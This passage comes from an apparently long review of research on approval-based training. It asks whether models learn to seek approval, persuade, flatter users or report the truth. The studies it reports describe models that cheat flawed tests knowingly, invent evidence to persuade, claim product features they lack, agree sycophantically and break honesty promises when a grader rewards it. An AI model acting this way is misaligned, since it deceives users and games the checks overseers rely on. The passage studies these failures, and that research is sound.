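If the copy trained on the judge's verdicts gives more wrong answers than the third copy, the cause must be that the judge's errors all lean the same way, since unreliable rewards alone would not explain the difference. Real training will be messier than the table. A copy may not know the right answer to a question. A copy trained by the judge might also learn something more general than his preferences, and on new questions it might then give correct answers that he would have rejected.

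*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI model served as the judge. Training on the judge's verdicts alone made the reward rise while accuracy fell. For that judge and those questions, aiming at endorsement differed in practice from aiming at correct answers.

Such a result would not have troubled Rorty much, since he could say that the answer key represents a better audience, one that would reject the approved answers. The result does count against the cruder claim that a trainer who rewards endorsement has done all she could to reward truth. The opposite result would also be hard to interpret, since two copies might score alike simply because the judge made few mistakes.

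The test could show even less about how people inquire. Wrenn's truth-seeker stood out because he questioned his neighbours' standards, and neither copy does anything similar during training. The copy rewarded by the key can't dispute the key, just as the other can't dispute the judge, and if the key contains a mistake, ideal training will teach that mistake. Only the researcher questions any standards in the experiment, when she compares the judge's verdicts with the key.

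Price's norm also works between speakers, who blame one another when they disagree. To approximate this, a researcher could train two groups of models to discuss questions, and in one group reduce the reward whenever the models left a disagreement unexamined. If that group argued more and corrected more of its errors, the result would support Price's view of what the norm is good for. But it would not show that people follow such a norm, because the researcher would have trained the norm into the models.

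## Do approval-trained answerers become more persuasive and more agreeable?

Approval training could make an answerer's responses more persuasive, including the wrong ones, or make them follow the opinions of whoever is asking. These two effects are easy to confuse. Suppose a user is sure that antibiotics cure colds. An agreeable answerer tells her she is right. A persuasive one might change her mind, or might convince her doctor that antibiotics cure colds. Researchers measure persuasion by what readers accept, and agreement by how much an answer changes with the user's views.

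### Wrong answers that pass inspection

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether people would miss more of a model's errors after RLHF. They trained models with seven billion parameters on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had the story in front of them and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it on their own tests. Evaluators in both tasks earned more money for correct verdicts.

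For the stories, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. Evaluators in a pilot had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, so this reward was about as easy to satisfy as the evaluators were.

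| Task and source of the reward | Rise in answers that evaluators approved | Evaluators' wrong verdicts, before → after training | Wrong answers they accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

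Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct answers hardly changed. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the increase. The evaluators didn't try less hard either, since they spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds against 540).

Training made errors in the answers harder to see. Before training, the model sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other within an answer. Afterwards it defended one option throughout and supported it with invented evidence that looked relevant. Its programs became more tangled, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. One such program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests for its problem. The untrained model's program passed 58.3%, but its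 clearer layout made the fault easy to find.

Wen and colleagues also trained a copy of the model that was rewarded only for correct answers, which is close to the comparison between a judge and an answer key described earlier. Accuracy rose, and evaluators accepted wrong answers far less often than after the original training, though the researchers checked this on only 160 of the 250 questions. This is evidence that the imperfect reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the persuasion.

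In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious faults in that paper's code. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), but the code cut them to 482 tokens before the model saw them in training. A check with GPT-4o suggested that 86–88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model saw no story, so it could judge only how an argument sounded. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

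Chandna and colleagues then gave the full stories to both the answerer and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Training on human preferences now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned to do little better than guess, so most of the gain depended on the full stories. They reran only the setting that used Chatbot Arena votes and did not repeat the study with human evaluators, so nobody knows whether the remaining wrong answers had become more convincing.

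Wen and colleagues reply in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They say that cutting long inputs is common in training software, and that a reward model without the story represents people who have no time to read it. The second point is reasonable, since raters often judge answers about documents they haven't read, but it doesn't explain why the answerer shouldn't see the story either. If the answerer can't find the right option and the reward model can't recognise it, training can improve little except the argument. Wen and colleagues' result for the stories shows how persuasive wrong answers can become in that situation, which a rater with an obscure question may well face, but it doesn't show that RLHF usually has this effect.

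The programming result is harder to dismiss because most of the problem descriptions were intact, although the code cut off about 30% of them and a length limit may have encouraged dense programs. The reward in that task came from tests rather than a judge, so a verifiable reward can also teach a model to satisfy hurried people if the tests are as weak as the checks those people make.

### Rewarding a change of mind

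Several later experiments explicitly reward messages for how far they shift their audience's views. They show what happens to accuracy when a reward favours persuasion, but they can't show that ordinary approval training makes answers more persuasive. The largest, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), tested 19 models on 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant rated a political statement on a 100-point scale, discussed the issue with a model instructed to argue one side, and rated the statement again.

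Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 of these conversations to predict how much a reply would change the person's opinion. At each turn, the answering model drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. For two Llama models, this selection increased persuasion by 2.32 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. Because the researchers assigned the conditions at random, they can attribute both changes to the selection. Unlike training, selection does not change the model's parameters, but it favours the same kind of answer that training on the reward would.

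By contrast, training the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations raised the share of their claims that were accurate by 4.89 percentage points, but did not reliably make them more persuasive. Learning from successful persuaders therefore doesn't have to reduce accuracy. Accuracy may have risen because some of the conversations came from stronger models.

Two versions of GPT-4o differed much more. The March 2025 version was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.53 percentage points lower. Hackenburg and colleagues treat the two versions as equal in size, so OpenAI's later training is the likely cause. OpenAI has not published enough about that training to show whether training on human approval or some other part of it was responsible.

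False claims seem to have been a by-product of persuasion in these conversations. The models persuaded people mainly by making many checkable claims, and each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. When the researchers told the March version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, it made more than 25 such claims per conversation, but only 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. When they told a large Llama model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model rated the claims' accuracy, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

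Fabrication was more closely linked to success in a simulated courtroom. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had small Qwen models act as the prosecutor in historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A larger Qwen model acted as a juror and gave a probability of conviction after each of three arguments. The reward was the total rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. Each trial came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could count claims with no basis in it.

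When the juror began at a 10% probability of conviction, the average increase in that probability went from 49 percentage points before training to 86 afterwards for the smaller prosecutor model, and from 37 to 86 for the larger. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The fabrication carried over to two settings outside the training, persuading a buyer to view a house and persuading a patient to follow nutrition advice. Across 8,800 trials with varied instructions, Wei and colleagues found that misrepresentation, fabrication and pressing the juror to change its belief were associated with some of the largest shifts. Logical appeals were also associated with larger shifts, but the reward did not favor them over invented evidence.

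The juror in these trials was a language model, and the same model labelled the fabrications, so its particular weaknesses may have affected both measurements. The people in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues were no easier to persuade with invented facts. Finding out whether the difference comes from the audience or the task would require a courtroom experiment with human jurors.

Percentage increases can make small effects of this kind look dramatic. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou trained two models with eight billion parameters to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Twenty simulated readers, all run by GPT-4o mini, compared two messages, and El and Zou trained the model on the one that most of them preferred. In one version of the training, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments. El and Zou report that disinformation in the Qwen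 model's social media posts rose by 188.6%, from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%. Disinformation in its election messages rose from 5.70% to 7.23%, and misrepresentation in sales pitches stayed below 3% for both models.

Disinformation and the readers' approval did not always rise together. The simulated readers preferred the Llama model's social media posts after training, yet disinformation in them fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. Misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose from 0.91% to 1.43% under the simpler training, although readers preferred the trained model's pitches only 50.08% of the time. Something other than the readers' preferences may have changed those pitches. El and Zou compare each model before and after training. Adding a copy trained on randomly chosen messages would help separate the readers' influence from the effects of extra training.

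They also showed the Llama model's product descriptions to people, who preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. So, at least for sales, the greater appeal extended from simulated readers to human ones. The researchers did not repeat this comparison for elections or social media.

Finished commercial models can persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI did better than elite debaters, four of them world champions, at changing people's views on social and political issues. This comparison doesn't show which part of training made the AI persuasive, and the ability could come largely from the text it first learned from.

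### An audience of one

The persuasive models argued for a side the researchers had chosen, often against the listener's own view, whereas a sycophantic model adopts the listener's side. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for sycophancy that uses quarrels people posted on Reddit for strangers to judge. Readers had decided that the poster was not to blame, and the test also retells the story from the other party's point of view. A model that clears both parties may please each of them, but it couldn't defend both verdicts to someone who had read both accounts.

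Rorty's inquirer seeks agreement from more and more people, including those likely to object. Agreeing with one user is a much narrower aim. A model can do it without answering anyone else's objections, and it can end up telling two people opposite things. Even a panel of hurried raters is harder to satisfy, because its members may disagree with the user and with each other.

The usual explanation of sycophancy is that it comes from the preferences of the people who choose between answers. This explanation draws heavily on work by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, who reported in 2023 that five commercial assistants were sycophantic. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), they also examined existing preference data and found that people were more likely to choose replies that matched the user's views. Yang and colleagues add that people and reward models in the 2023 study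 often preferred well-written sycophantic replies. These findings made raters' preferences a plausible cause, but finding sycophancy in finished assistants and a matching preference in the data doesn't establish that the preference caused the sycophancy. In February 2026, Shapira and colleagues still described the evidence as mostly observational.

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 leaves the same uncertainty. The reward based on users' thumbs ratings was one of several changes, including others to the model's memory and the freshness of its data. OpenAI said each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. Its early assessment was that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

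On OpenAI's account, the primary reward signal had been restraining a tendency toward sycophancy that the thumbs signal encouraged. OpenAI doesn't say what the primary signal measured, though it says its rewards consider correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like an answer, among other things. It also doesn't report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would have tested the explanation. Its checks before release didn't specifically measure sycophancy. The company promised to add such a measurement and to treat such problems as reasons to block a release, even when users in trials liked the model.

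Those trial users were judging one particular model, and people's general preference for agreement may be weaker than the episode suggests. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out that agreement is often correct, as when a user says that Canberra is the capital of Australia. They therefore distinguish inappropriate agreement, in which the model endorses something it should correct or qualify. They checked a grading model against human labels, which it matched more than 90% of the time, and then applied it to three collections of human choices.

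| Collection of choices | Chosen answer was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: paid workers choosing as if they were the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena: visitors voting on answers | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment: annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

People favoured the more agreeable answer in all three collections, but only slightly in the third, and often when the user was right. When the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the more agreeable answer won more often than it lost on Chatbot Arena, by 23.4 percentage points, but lost slightly more often than it won in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the instructions and the choice of annotators matter, since a visitor voting for a favourite answer has a different task from someone taking part in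 a study of diverse values. Chatbot Arena visitors also judge answers to their own questions, so the result there fits the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues about such votes, but the collections differ in too many other ways to test it.

Preferring one of two answers is also different from trusting it. Yang and colleagues cite experiments in which sycophantic models made people more dependent and more overconfident, and misled novices trying to solve problems. If people come to depend on an agreeable model, their continued use of it would be poor evidence that its answers are right.

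### Where in training agreement appears

Yang and colleagues tested the usual explanation by measuring sycophancy before and after each stage of training. They used three small models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, because the developers had released copies from the intermediate stages. In one test, they challenged the model's correct answers to mathematical and medical questions and recorded how often it abandoned them. In another, they gave the model a user's opinions on politics, philosophy or language technology and asked for its own. In a third, they measured how readily the model, when asked for personal advice, validated users, avoided direct guidance or accepted users' assumptions. The table gives each model's scores immediately before and after it was trained on preferences between answers.

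| Test | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when challenged | 53.4% → 48.0% | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
| Shares the user's stated opinion | 91.8% → 91.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
| Affirms the user when giving personal advice | 76.6% → 74.2% | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

Preference training increased sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, reduced it in four and made no difference in one. Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training. Models that had only learned to continue text gave up their correct answers at least 59% of the time. Training on example answers then made the models much more affirming in personal advice, raising their scores from 41–53% to 74–84%.

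OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose most, by 11.7 points, in the final training stage, which followed preference training and used verifiable rewards. This counts against the expectation that sycophancy disappears once a fixed check replaces the judge. The experiment doesn't show why rewarding answers to checkable problems also affected agreement with opinions.

These results show that preference training was not the main source of sycophancy in three small models, but they don't rule it out in general. Many of the example answers came from larger commercial models that had gone through preference training, so the small models may have learned sycophancy by imitating those answers. Yang and colleagues also looked for a pattern of internal activity that accompanies agreement. In all three models' preference data, the chosen answers matched this pattern slightly more than the rejected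 ones. The example answers matched it about as strongly as the preference data did, but there were 7 to 43 times as many example answers.

To isolate the effect of the reward, researchers have to vary the judge and keep the rest of training the same. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did this with a three-billion-parameter Llama model. They picked 20 admirable qualities, such as empathy and supportiveness, and had a Claude model write a rubric for each. They did not mention sycophancy in their request, but in the rubric for social harmony, Claude told the judge to reward answers that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". For each quality, they trained one copy of the Llama model with a judge that favoured it and another with a judge that favoured its opposite.

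After 1,000 steps, the copies whose judges favoured the quality agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time on average, compared with 36.93% for their counterparts. The gap had been 0.34 percentage points after ten steps. By the end, it was positive for all 20 qualities and largest for supportiveness, at almost six points. This is good evidence that the judge's standards caused the difference. However, the researchers had deliberately picked qualities likely to have this effect. When they picked 20 qualities at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

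When the judge had no particular quality to favour, 37.89% of answers were inappropriate. Most of the judges that favoured an opposite quality brought the rate slightly below that, so approval can reduce sycophancy as well as increase it. These differences are small compared with the roughly 37% of answers that were inappropriate under almost any judge, which training on rubrics neither created nor removed.

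### Sycophancy in the models of 2026

Commercial models differ widely in how often they agree when they shouldn't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, on 3,298 messages written to invite agreement. Rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, with some Claude models close to zero. Several of the companies have since released newer models.

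On average, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who showed little openness to disagreement and with 14.0% from users who showed a lot. Adding a paragraph about the user just before the message raised the overall rate by almost seven percentage points. The rate rose in every model, though by only 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and by 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A description of somebody else made little difference. No training took place between these tests, so the same model can be more or less sycophantic depending on the information it is given about the user. The users were synthetic, and the researchers warn that their rates don't estimate how often sycophancy happens in ordinary use.

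The gap between GPT-4o Mini and Claude 4.6 Opus is not clear evidence of progress, because the two models come from different companies and differ in much besides age. After the 2025 withdrawal, OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to change its training and ChatGPT's standing instructions. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), which covers 106 models, cites a document that describes a training reward aimed specifically at sycophancy. Such a reward might well lower the rates, but a developer would have to train the same model with and without it to measure its effect.

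A low rate of inappropriate agreement can also make a model look better than it is. The test messages contain claims that are false, contested or impossible to verify, but none that are plainly correct. A model that contradicted every user would therefore score very well, although it would be wrong whenever the user was right.

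## Do the models learn to seek approval or to report what is so?

A model that agrees with users too readily, or whose errors get past hurried evaluators, may have learned to predict what its judges will accept. It may instead have false beliefs that it reports faithfully, or habits that happen to please its judges. As long as the judges are right, a model gets the same reward for predicting their verdict as for reporting the truth.

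In 2021 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit in California, named these two strategies in a report called *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Its example is a vault that holds a diamond and has a camera. The model that runs the vault has information that the camera doesn't show, and its developers want it to answer questions about the diamond. A direct translator answers from the model's own information. A human simulator predicts what a person watching the footage would conclude and gives that as its answer.

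Suppose that a thief takes the diamond. On some nights he leaves an empty stand in view, and on others he tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. A judge who watches the footage rewards the answer that fits what he sees:

| | Camera shows an empty stand | Photograph covers the lens |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | "Gone" (earns the reward) | "Gone" (earns nothing) |
| Human simulator | "Gone" (earns the reward) | "Still there" (earns the reward) |

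If the training examples include only empty stands, the translator and the simulator earn the same reward, and the result of training depends on which is easier to reach from the starting model. If 2 nights in 100 involve a photograph, the translator earns the reward 98% of the time and the simulator earns it every time, so the judge's errors favour the simulator. If a developer managed to remove all the photograph nights, the simulator would lose this advantage, but she still couldn't tell from the reward which model she had. To find out, she needs cases where the judge is wrong and the model has the right information, and a way to measure that information separately from the model's answer.

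### Customers who see only the price

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built such cases from online shopping. A customer choosing among three products sees only their prices and asks a shop's assistant about one feature, such as whether a television has an OLED screen. The assistant has a list of the products' features. For each of 1,200 scenarios, the researchers made three versions of the list, in which the cheapest product had the feature, lacked it, or had no entry for it.

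They ran two small models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, on these scenarios before and after RLHF aimed at customers' immediate satisfaction. Another model classified each reply by whether the assistant had claimed the feature, denied it or expressed uncertainty. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8b, before → after training.

| What the list said | Claimed the feature | Expressed uncertainty | Denied the feature |
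|---|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% | 3.7% → 1.2% |
| No entry | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% | 16.8% → 5.8% |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% | 61.9% → 25.8% |

To measure how closely the claims followed the list, Liang and colleagues used Cramér's V, a statistic for the association between two sets of categories:

V = √( χ² / (n × (k − 1)) )

Here χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the counts in the table depart from what we would expect if the claims were unrelated to the list, n is the number of replies, and k is the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller (here both are 3). V is 0 if the assistant gives the same mix of replies whatever the list says, and 1 if the list completely determines the reply. It fell from 0.575 before training to 0.269 after. By the same calculation, V for Llama-2-7b fell from about 0.43 to 0.21. V doesn't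 measure accuracy, since an assistant that claimed every missing feature and denied every real one could also score highly. The table shows that the replies shifted towards telling customers that the product has what they want.

To check whether the assistant had come to believe its claims, Liang and colleagues asked the model about the feature in a multiple-choice question and took the probability it gave to an answer as its internal belief. After training, the model claimed features much more often, even when it gave them a low probability. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become "uncommitted to reporting" the facts more than confused about them. They base this on a plot of claims against beliefs and give no figure for how much the beliefs changed. If they are right, the model mostly did not develop the "strategic delusion" that worried Evans and colleagues, in which a system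 comes to believe whatever earns reward.

They also computed a Bullshit Index, named for Frankfurt's idea of speech that is indifferent to truth. It is 1 minus the size of the correlation between the model's beliefs and its claims, so it is near 0 both for a sincere speaker and for one who systematically says the opposite of what he believes. Training raised it by 0.285. But a liar can also score high. A used-car seller who tells nearly every buyer that the gearbox is sound will score close to 1 even if he knows exactly which gearboxes are failing, and so is lying to some buyers and telling others the truth. So the index can't show whether the trained model resembles Frankfurt's bullshitter or his liar.

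The experiment also can't distinguish a human simulator, which predicts what would please each customer, from a model that simply learned to say yes. Every customer wanted the feature, so both would have given the same replies. A habit of saying yes can't fully explain the results, though, because after training the assistant still denied the feature 25.8% of the time when the product lacked it, compared with 1.2% when the product had it.

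The set-up also favours deception, because the customers couldn't check anything and the reward came before they had used what they bought. Liang and colleagues counted four kinds of misleading language, including true statements that omit something crucial. These rose by 27–58% in the shopping conversations, but by only 8–10% in a test covering 100 other assistant roles and 4–10% on political questions. The multiple-choice answers are an imperfect measure of what the model believes, because they are also outputs that training could have changed.

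### Changing what a model believes about its grader

One way to tell whether a model is simulating its judge or acting from habit is to change what the judge wants and see whether the model's behaviour changes too. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) does this with a grader, the automated process that scores a model's outputs. It calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

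*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking. A model trained to play a boat-racing game hacked its reward by spinning in circles to run up points, but it had no concept of a reward to seek. Conversely, a model might consider cheating on a programming test but solve the problem honestly because it reasons that a grader would probably catch the cheating. It would be seeking reward without hacking it, and its behaviour would look exactly as its developers intended.

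Højmark and colleagues trained the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and training manuals, that described the grader's preference as an established fact. They didn't state the preference in the prompt, where a capable model might treat it as false or detect a test. The documents never showed a model acting on the preference, so the model couldn't simply copy the behaviour.

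In an early version of the method, the documents described only one party's preference. A model that learned from them that the grader liked a certain programming style might infer that users liked it too, and adopt the style to please users. The researchers therefore trained one copy of the model on documents in which the grader preferred one style and users preferred another, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If both copies write in the style they believe the grader likes, a wish to please users can't explain it. The researchers first tested the method on three models, each trained to please a different party (the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership), and it identified the correct party in each case.

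They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more strongly with the grader against both users and OpenAI's leadership. The results changed comparatively little during the run when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and the leadership, so the increase was specific to the grader.

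Another test made the model choose between keeping a promise of honesty to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task. A late version's choice depended heavily on what it had learned the grader rewarded. It broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, but only 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership preferred finishing the task. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time in the same two cases.

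One would expect this pattern from a simulator, and a fixed habit can't produce it. But the grader in the documents was an automated one for code, so the result concerns reinforcement learning in general, not training on human approval. A model rewarded by people might form a much vaguer idea of what its judges want. The coding styles are also matters of taste, with no correct answer, and the promise concerns conduct. Neither test asked the model to report a fact it believed its judge was mistaken about.

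The effect may not be universal either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports an attempt, made during a training course, to repeat the experiment on versions of OLMo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The effect did not appear. OLMo 3 and o3 differ in too many ways for this to refute the original finding, but it suggests that reinforcement learning need not produce reward-seeking. Yang and colleagues found that OLMo 3 agreed with users' opinions considerably more after the same kind of training, so perhaps a model can become more agreeable without learning to represent what its grader rewards.

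### A model that distinguishes right from accepted

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, found signs of both the translator and the simulator in the same model, although the contrast between the two suggests that a model must be one or the other. They trained seven open models to write programs, rewarding them for passing a set of tests with three loopholes. They used a complete set of tests, which played no part in the reward, to measure whether the programs worked.

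In the main run, the model's pass rate on the flawed tests rose to 86%, while its pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% and then fell to 12%. At intervals, the researchers showed the model a fixed set of programs and asked whether each solved its problem, whether the tests would accept it, and how it might pass without solving the problem. Two other models scored the replies. Before cheating became common, the model got better first at judging correctness, then at predicting what the tests would accept, and then at reasoning about loopholes.

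The model's written reasoning on a sorting problem shows the change. At step 20 of training, the model sorted the list. By step 40, it was submitting an object that compares equal to anything in Python, and its reasoning apparently treated this as a solution. At step 80, its reasoning expressed uncertainty about whether the trick counted. At step 140, the model wrote that the trick did not solve the problem but would pass the tests, and submitted it anyway.

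By that point the model could tell which answer was right and which would be accepted, and the reward determined which one it gave. When the researchers switched to the complete tests, the model cheated less but could still identify the loopholes, and it soon cheated again when they brought the flawed tests back. Removing the patterns of internal activity associated with the three abilities reduced cheating while largely preserving coding accuracy, which suggests that the abilities contributed to the cheating.

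The model in this experiment submitted the wrong program even though it could judge correctness. A developer whose approval-trained model answers correctly when questioned in private therefore has less reason to conclude that it has learned to report the truth. The experiment is an imperfect guide to training on human approval, though, because test suites are more predictable than people, and a model can find a loophole in a program more easily than a rater's blind spots.

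### When reward-seeking should spread

Researchers have begun to ask mathematically why training makes some traits more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which Teun van der Weij wrote with colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition for measuring the pressures that spread a trait. A related paper, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), borrows an equation from evolutionary biology, named after the geneticist George Price (not the philosopher Huw Price). For a trait that each of a model's attempts either has or lacks, the equation's main term amounts to:

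change in the trait's frequency ∝ f × (1 − f) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it)

A trait can spread even if nobody rewards it directly. In a small simulation that rewarded only the quality of an action, a trait that tended to accompany good actions became more common, and one that tended to accompany poor actions became rarer. A trait that no attempt displayed couldn't spread.

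Suppose half of the vault model's attempts simulate the judge and half translate, and the judge errs on 2 nights in 100. The average rewards differ by 0.02, and the right-hand side is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.005. If only one attempt in a thousand simulates the judge, the right-hand side is about 0.00002, so simulation spreads 250 times more slowly at first. If the judge never errs, the right-hand side is zero, and this pressure favours neither strategy.

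The variety of tasks in training may also affect whether a model learns to seek approval. *Physics of RL*, a forum post, describes a toy model in which an AI, on each attempt, either reasons about the reward or relies on a skill specific to one kind of task. Practice on one task carries over to similar tasks. If reasoning about reward starts with an advantage on average and carries over at least as well as the specific skills do, then adding more kinds of task eventually makes it dominate, even if it was rare at first. The post describes several of the assumptions as unrealistic, including that getting better at a task without reasoning about reward does not improve performance on attempts that use such reasoning. Apollo Research verified its own framework on different training pipelines and models, but the post only sketches experiments that would test the toy model.

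A commenter on the post objected that arithmetic also carries over to many tasks but is not reward-seeking. The same is true of working out what is so. Varied training may therefore weaken narrow habits, such as always saying yes, without favouring the simulator over the translator. If so, the simulator would need some other advantage, which the raters' errors could provide. If raters overlook invented evidence in legal answers and wrong doses in medical ones, predicting their judgments earns more reward in both subjects than reporting the truth.

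### Separating the remaining readings

These experiments provide evidence about the last of the four senses of "standard", what a trained model comes to pursue. The shopping results also provide evidence about what a reward measures, since customers' satisfaction rose while the claims became less accurate. None of the experiments addresses what "true" means or what designers want. They also do not rule out that feedback can give a model truth as its standard, because a model can have a standard and fail to meet it.

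Nobody has shown whether training on human approval makes a model predict its raters' opinions when it has better information than they do. An experiment could combine the shopping lists of Liang and colleagues with the invented documents of Højmark and colleagues. An assistant trained on raters' approval would have a private list showing whether a vacuum cleaner uses bags. Researchers would train one copy of the assistant on documents in which the raters think it does, and another on documents in which they think it doesn't. Both sets would include the fact that the raters have never seen the specifications, so their opinion is no evidence about the vacuum cleaner. The researchers would also vary what the private list shows, then ask each copy whether the vacuum cleaner uses bags.

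| What the model has learned | If only the private list changes | If only the raters' opinion changes |
|---|---|---|
| To report what it takes to be true | Its answer changes | Its answer stays the same |
| To predict the raters' verdict | Its answer stays the same | Its answer changes |
| A habit, such as saying yes | Its answer stays the same | Its answer stays the same |

Real models will probably fall between these rows, so the researchers would measure how strongly each change affects the answers. They would run the same test on the model before approval training and on a copy trained with an answer key. If changing the raters' opinion affected the approval-trained model's answers much more than those of either other model, approval training would have taught it to predict its raters.

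A false belief could still confuse the results, since a model that had come to misread its list would also fail to follow it. To check, the researchers could give the model a job in which no rater sees its answer, such as ordering supplies for the vacuum cleaner. If it tells the customer that the machine needs no bags but then orders a box of them, it has read the list correctly.

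## Do better raters, or checks against outcomes, help?

Approval training goes wrong on the questions that raters misjudge, whether the model has learned to predict their verdicts or has only picked up habits they like. A developer can therefore keep the training method and improve the verdicts, for example by hiring specialists or asking more people. She can also replace the verdicts with a check that doesn't depend on how an answer reads, such as an answer key.

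### What goes wrong in ordinary rating

Raters often disagree with themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues, in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched two public collections of ratings for cases where one person had scored the same or nearly the same thing more than once. One rater had scored a chatbot's ordinary greeting at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another, rating how harmful requests were, gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to the same request in different words. Among pairs of requests with the same meaning, 16.7% had ratings more than 30 points apart.

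Such errors matter more because they don't cancel out. The more consistent half of the raters judged requests about 13 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half, which is why removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The researchers could not predict inconsistency from raters' demographics, politics or psychology, so a developer can't easily screen for it when hiring, but she can detect it by asking raters the same question twice.

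The remaining raters may still have been wrong. Someone who has always believed that people use only 10% of their brains will give the same wrong answer every time. Someone who scores nearly every request close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which may account for part of the 13-point gap. Harm also has no answer key, so nobody can say whether the reversed verdicts were improvements. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters this way produces a better reward model.

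On factual questions, confident wording can turn raters' verdicts upside down. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues described earlier, crowdworkers and the researchers marked factual errors in answers written in different tones:

| Tone of the answers | Answers in which crowdworkers marked a factual error | Answers in which the researchers marked one |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
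| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

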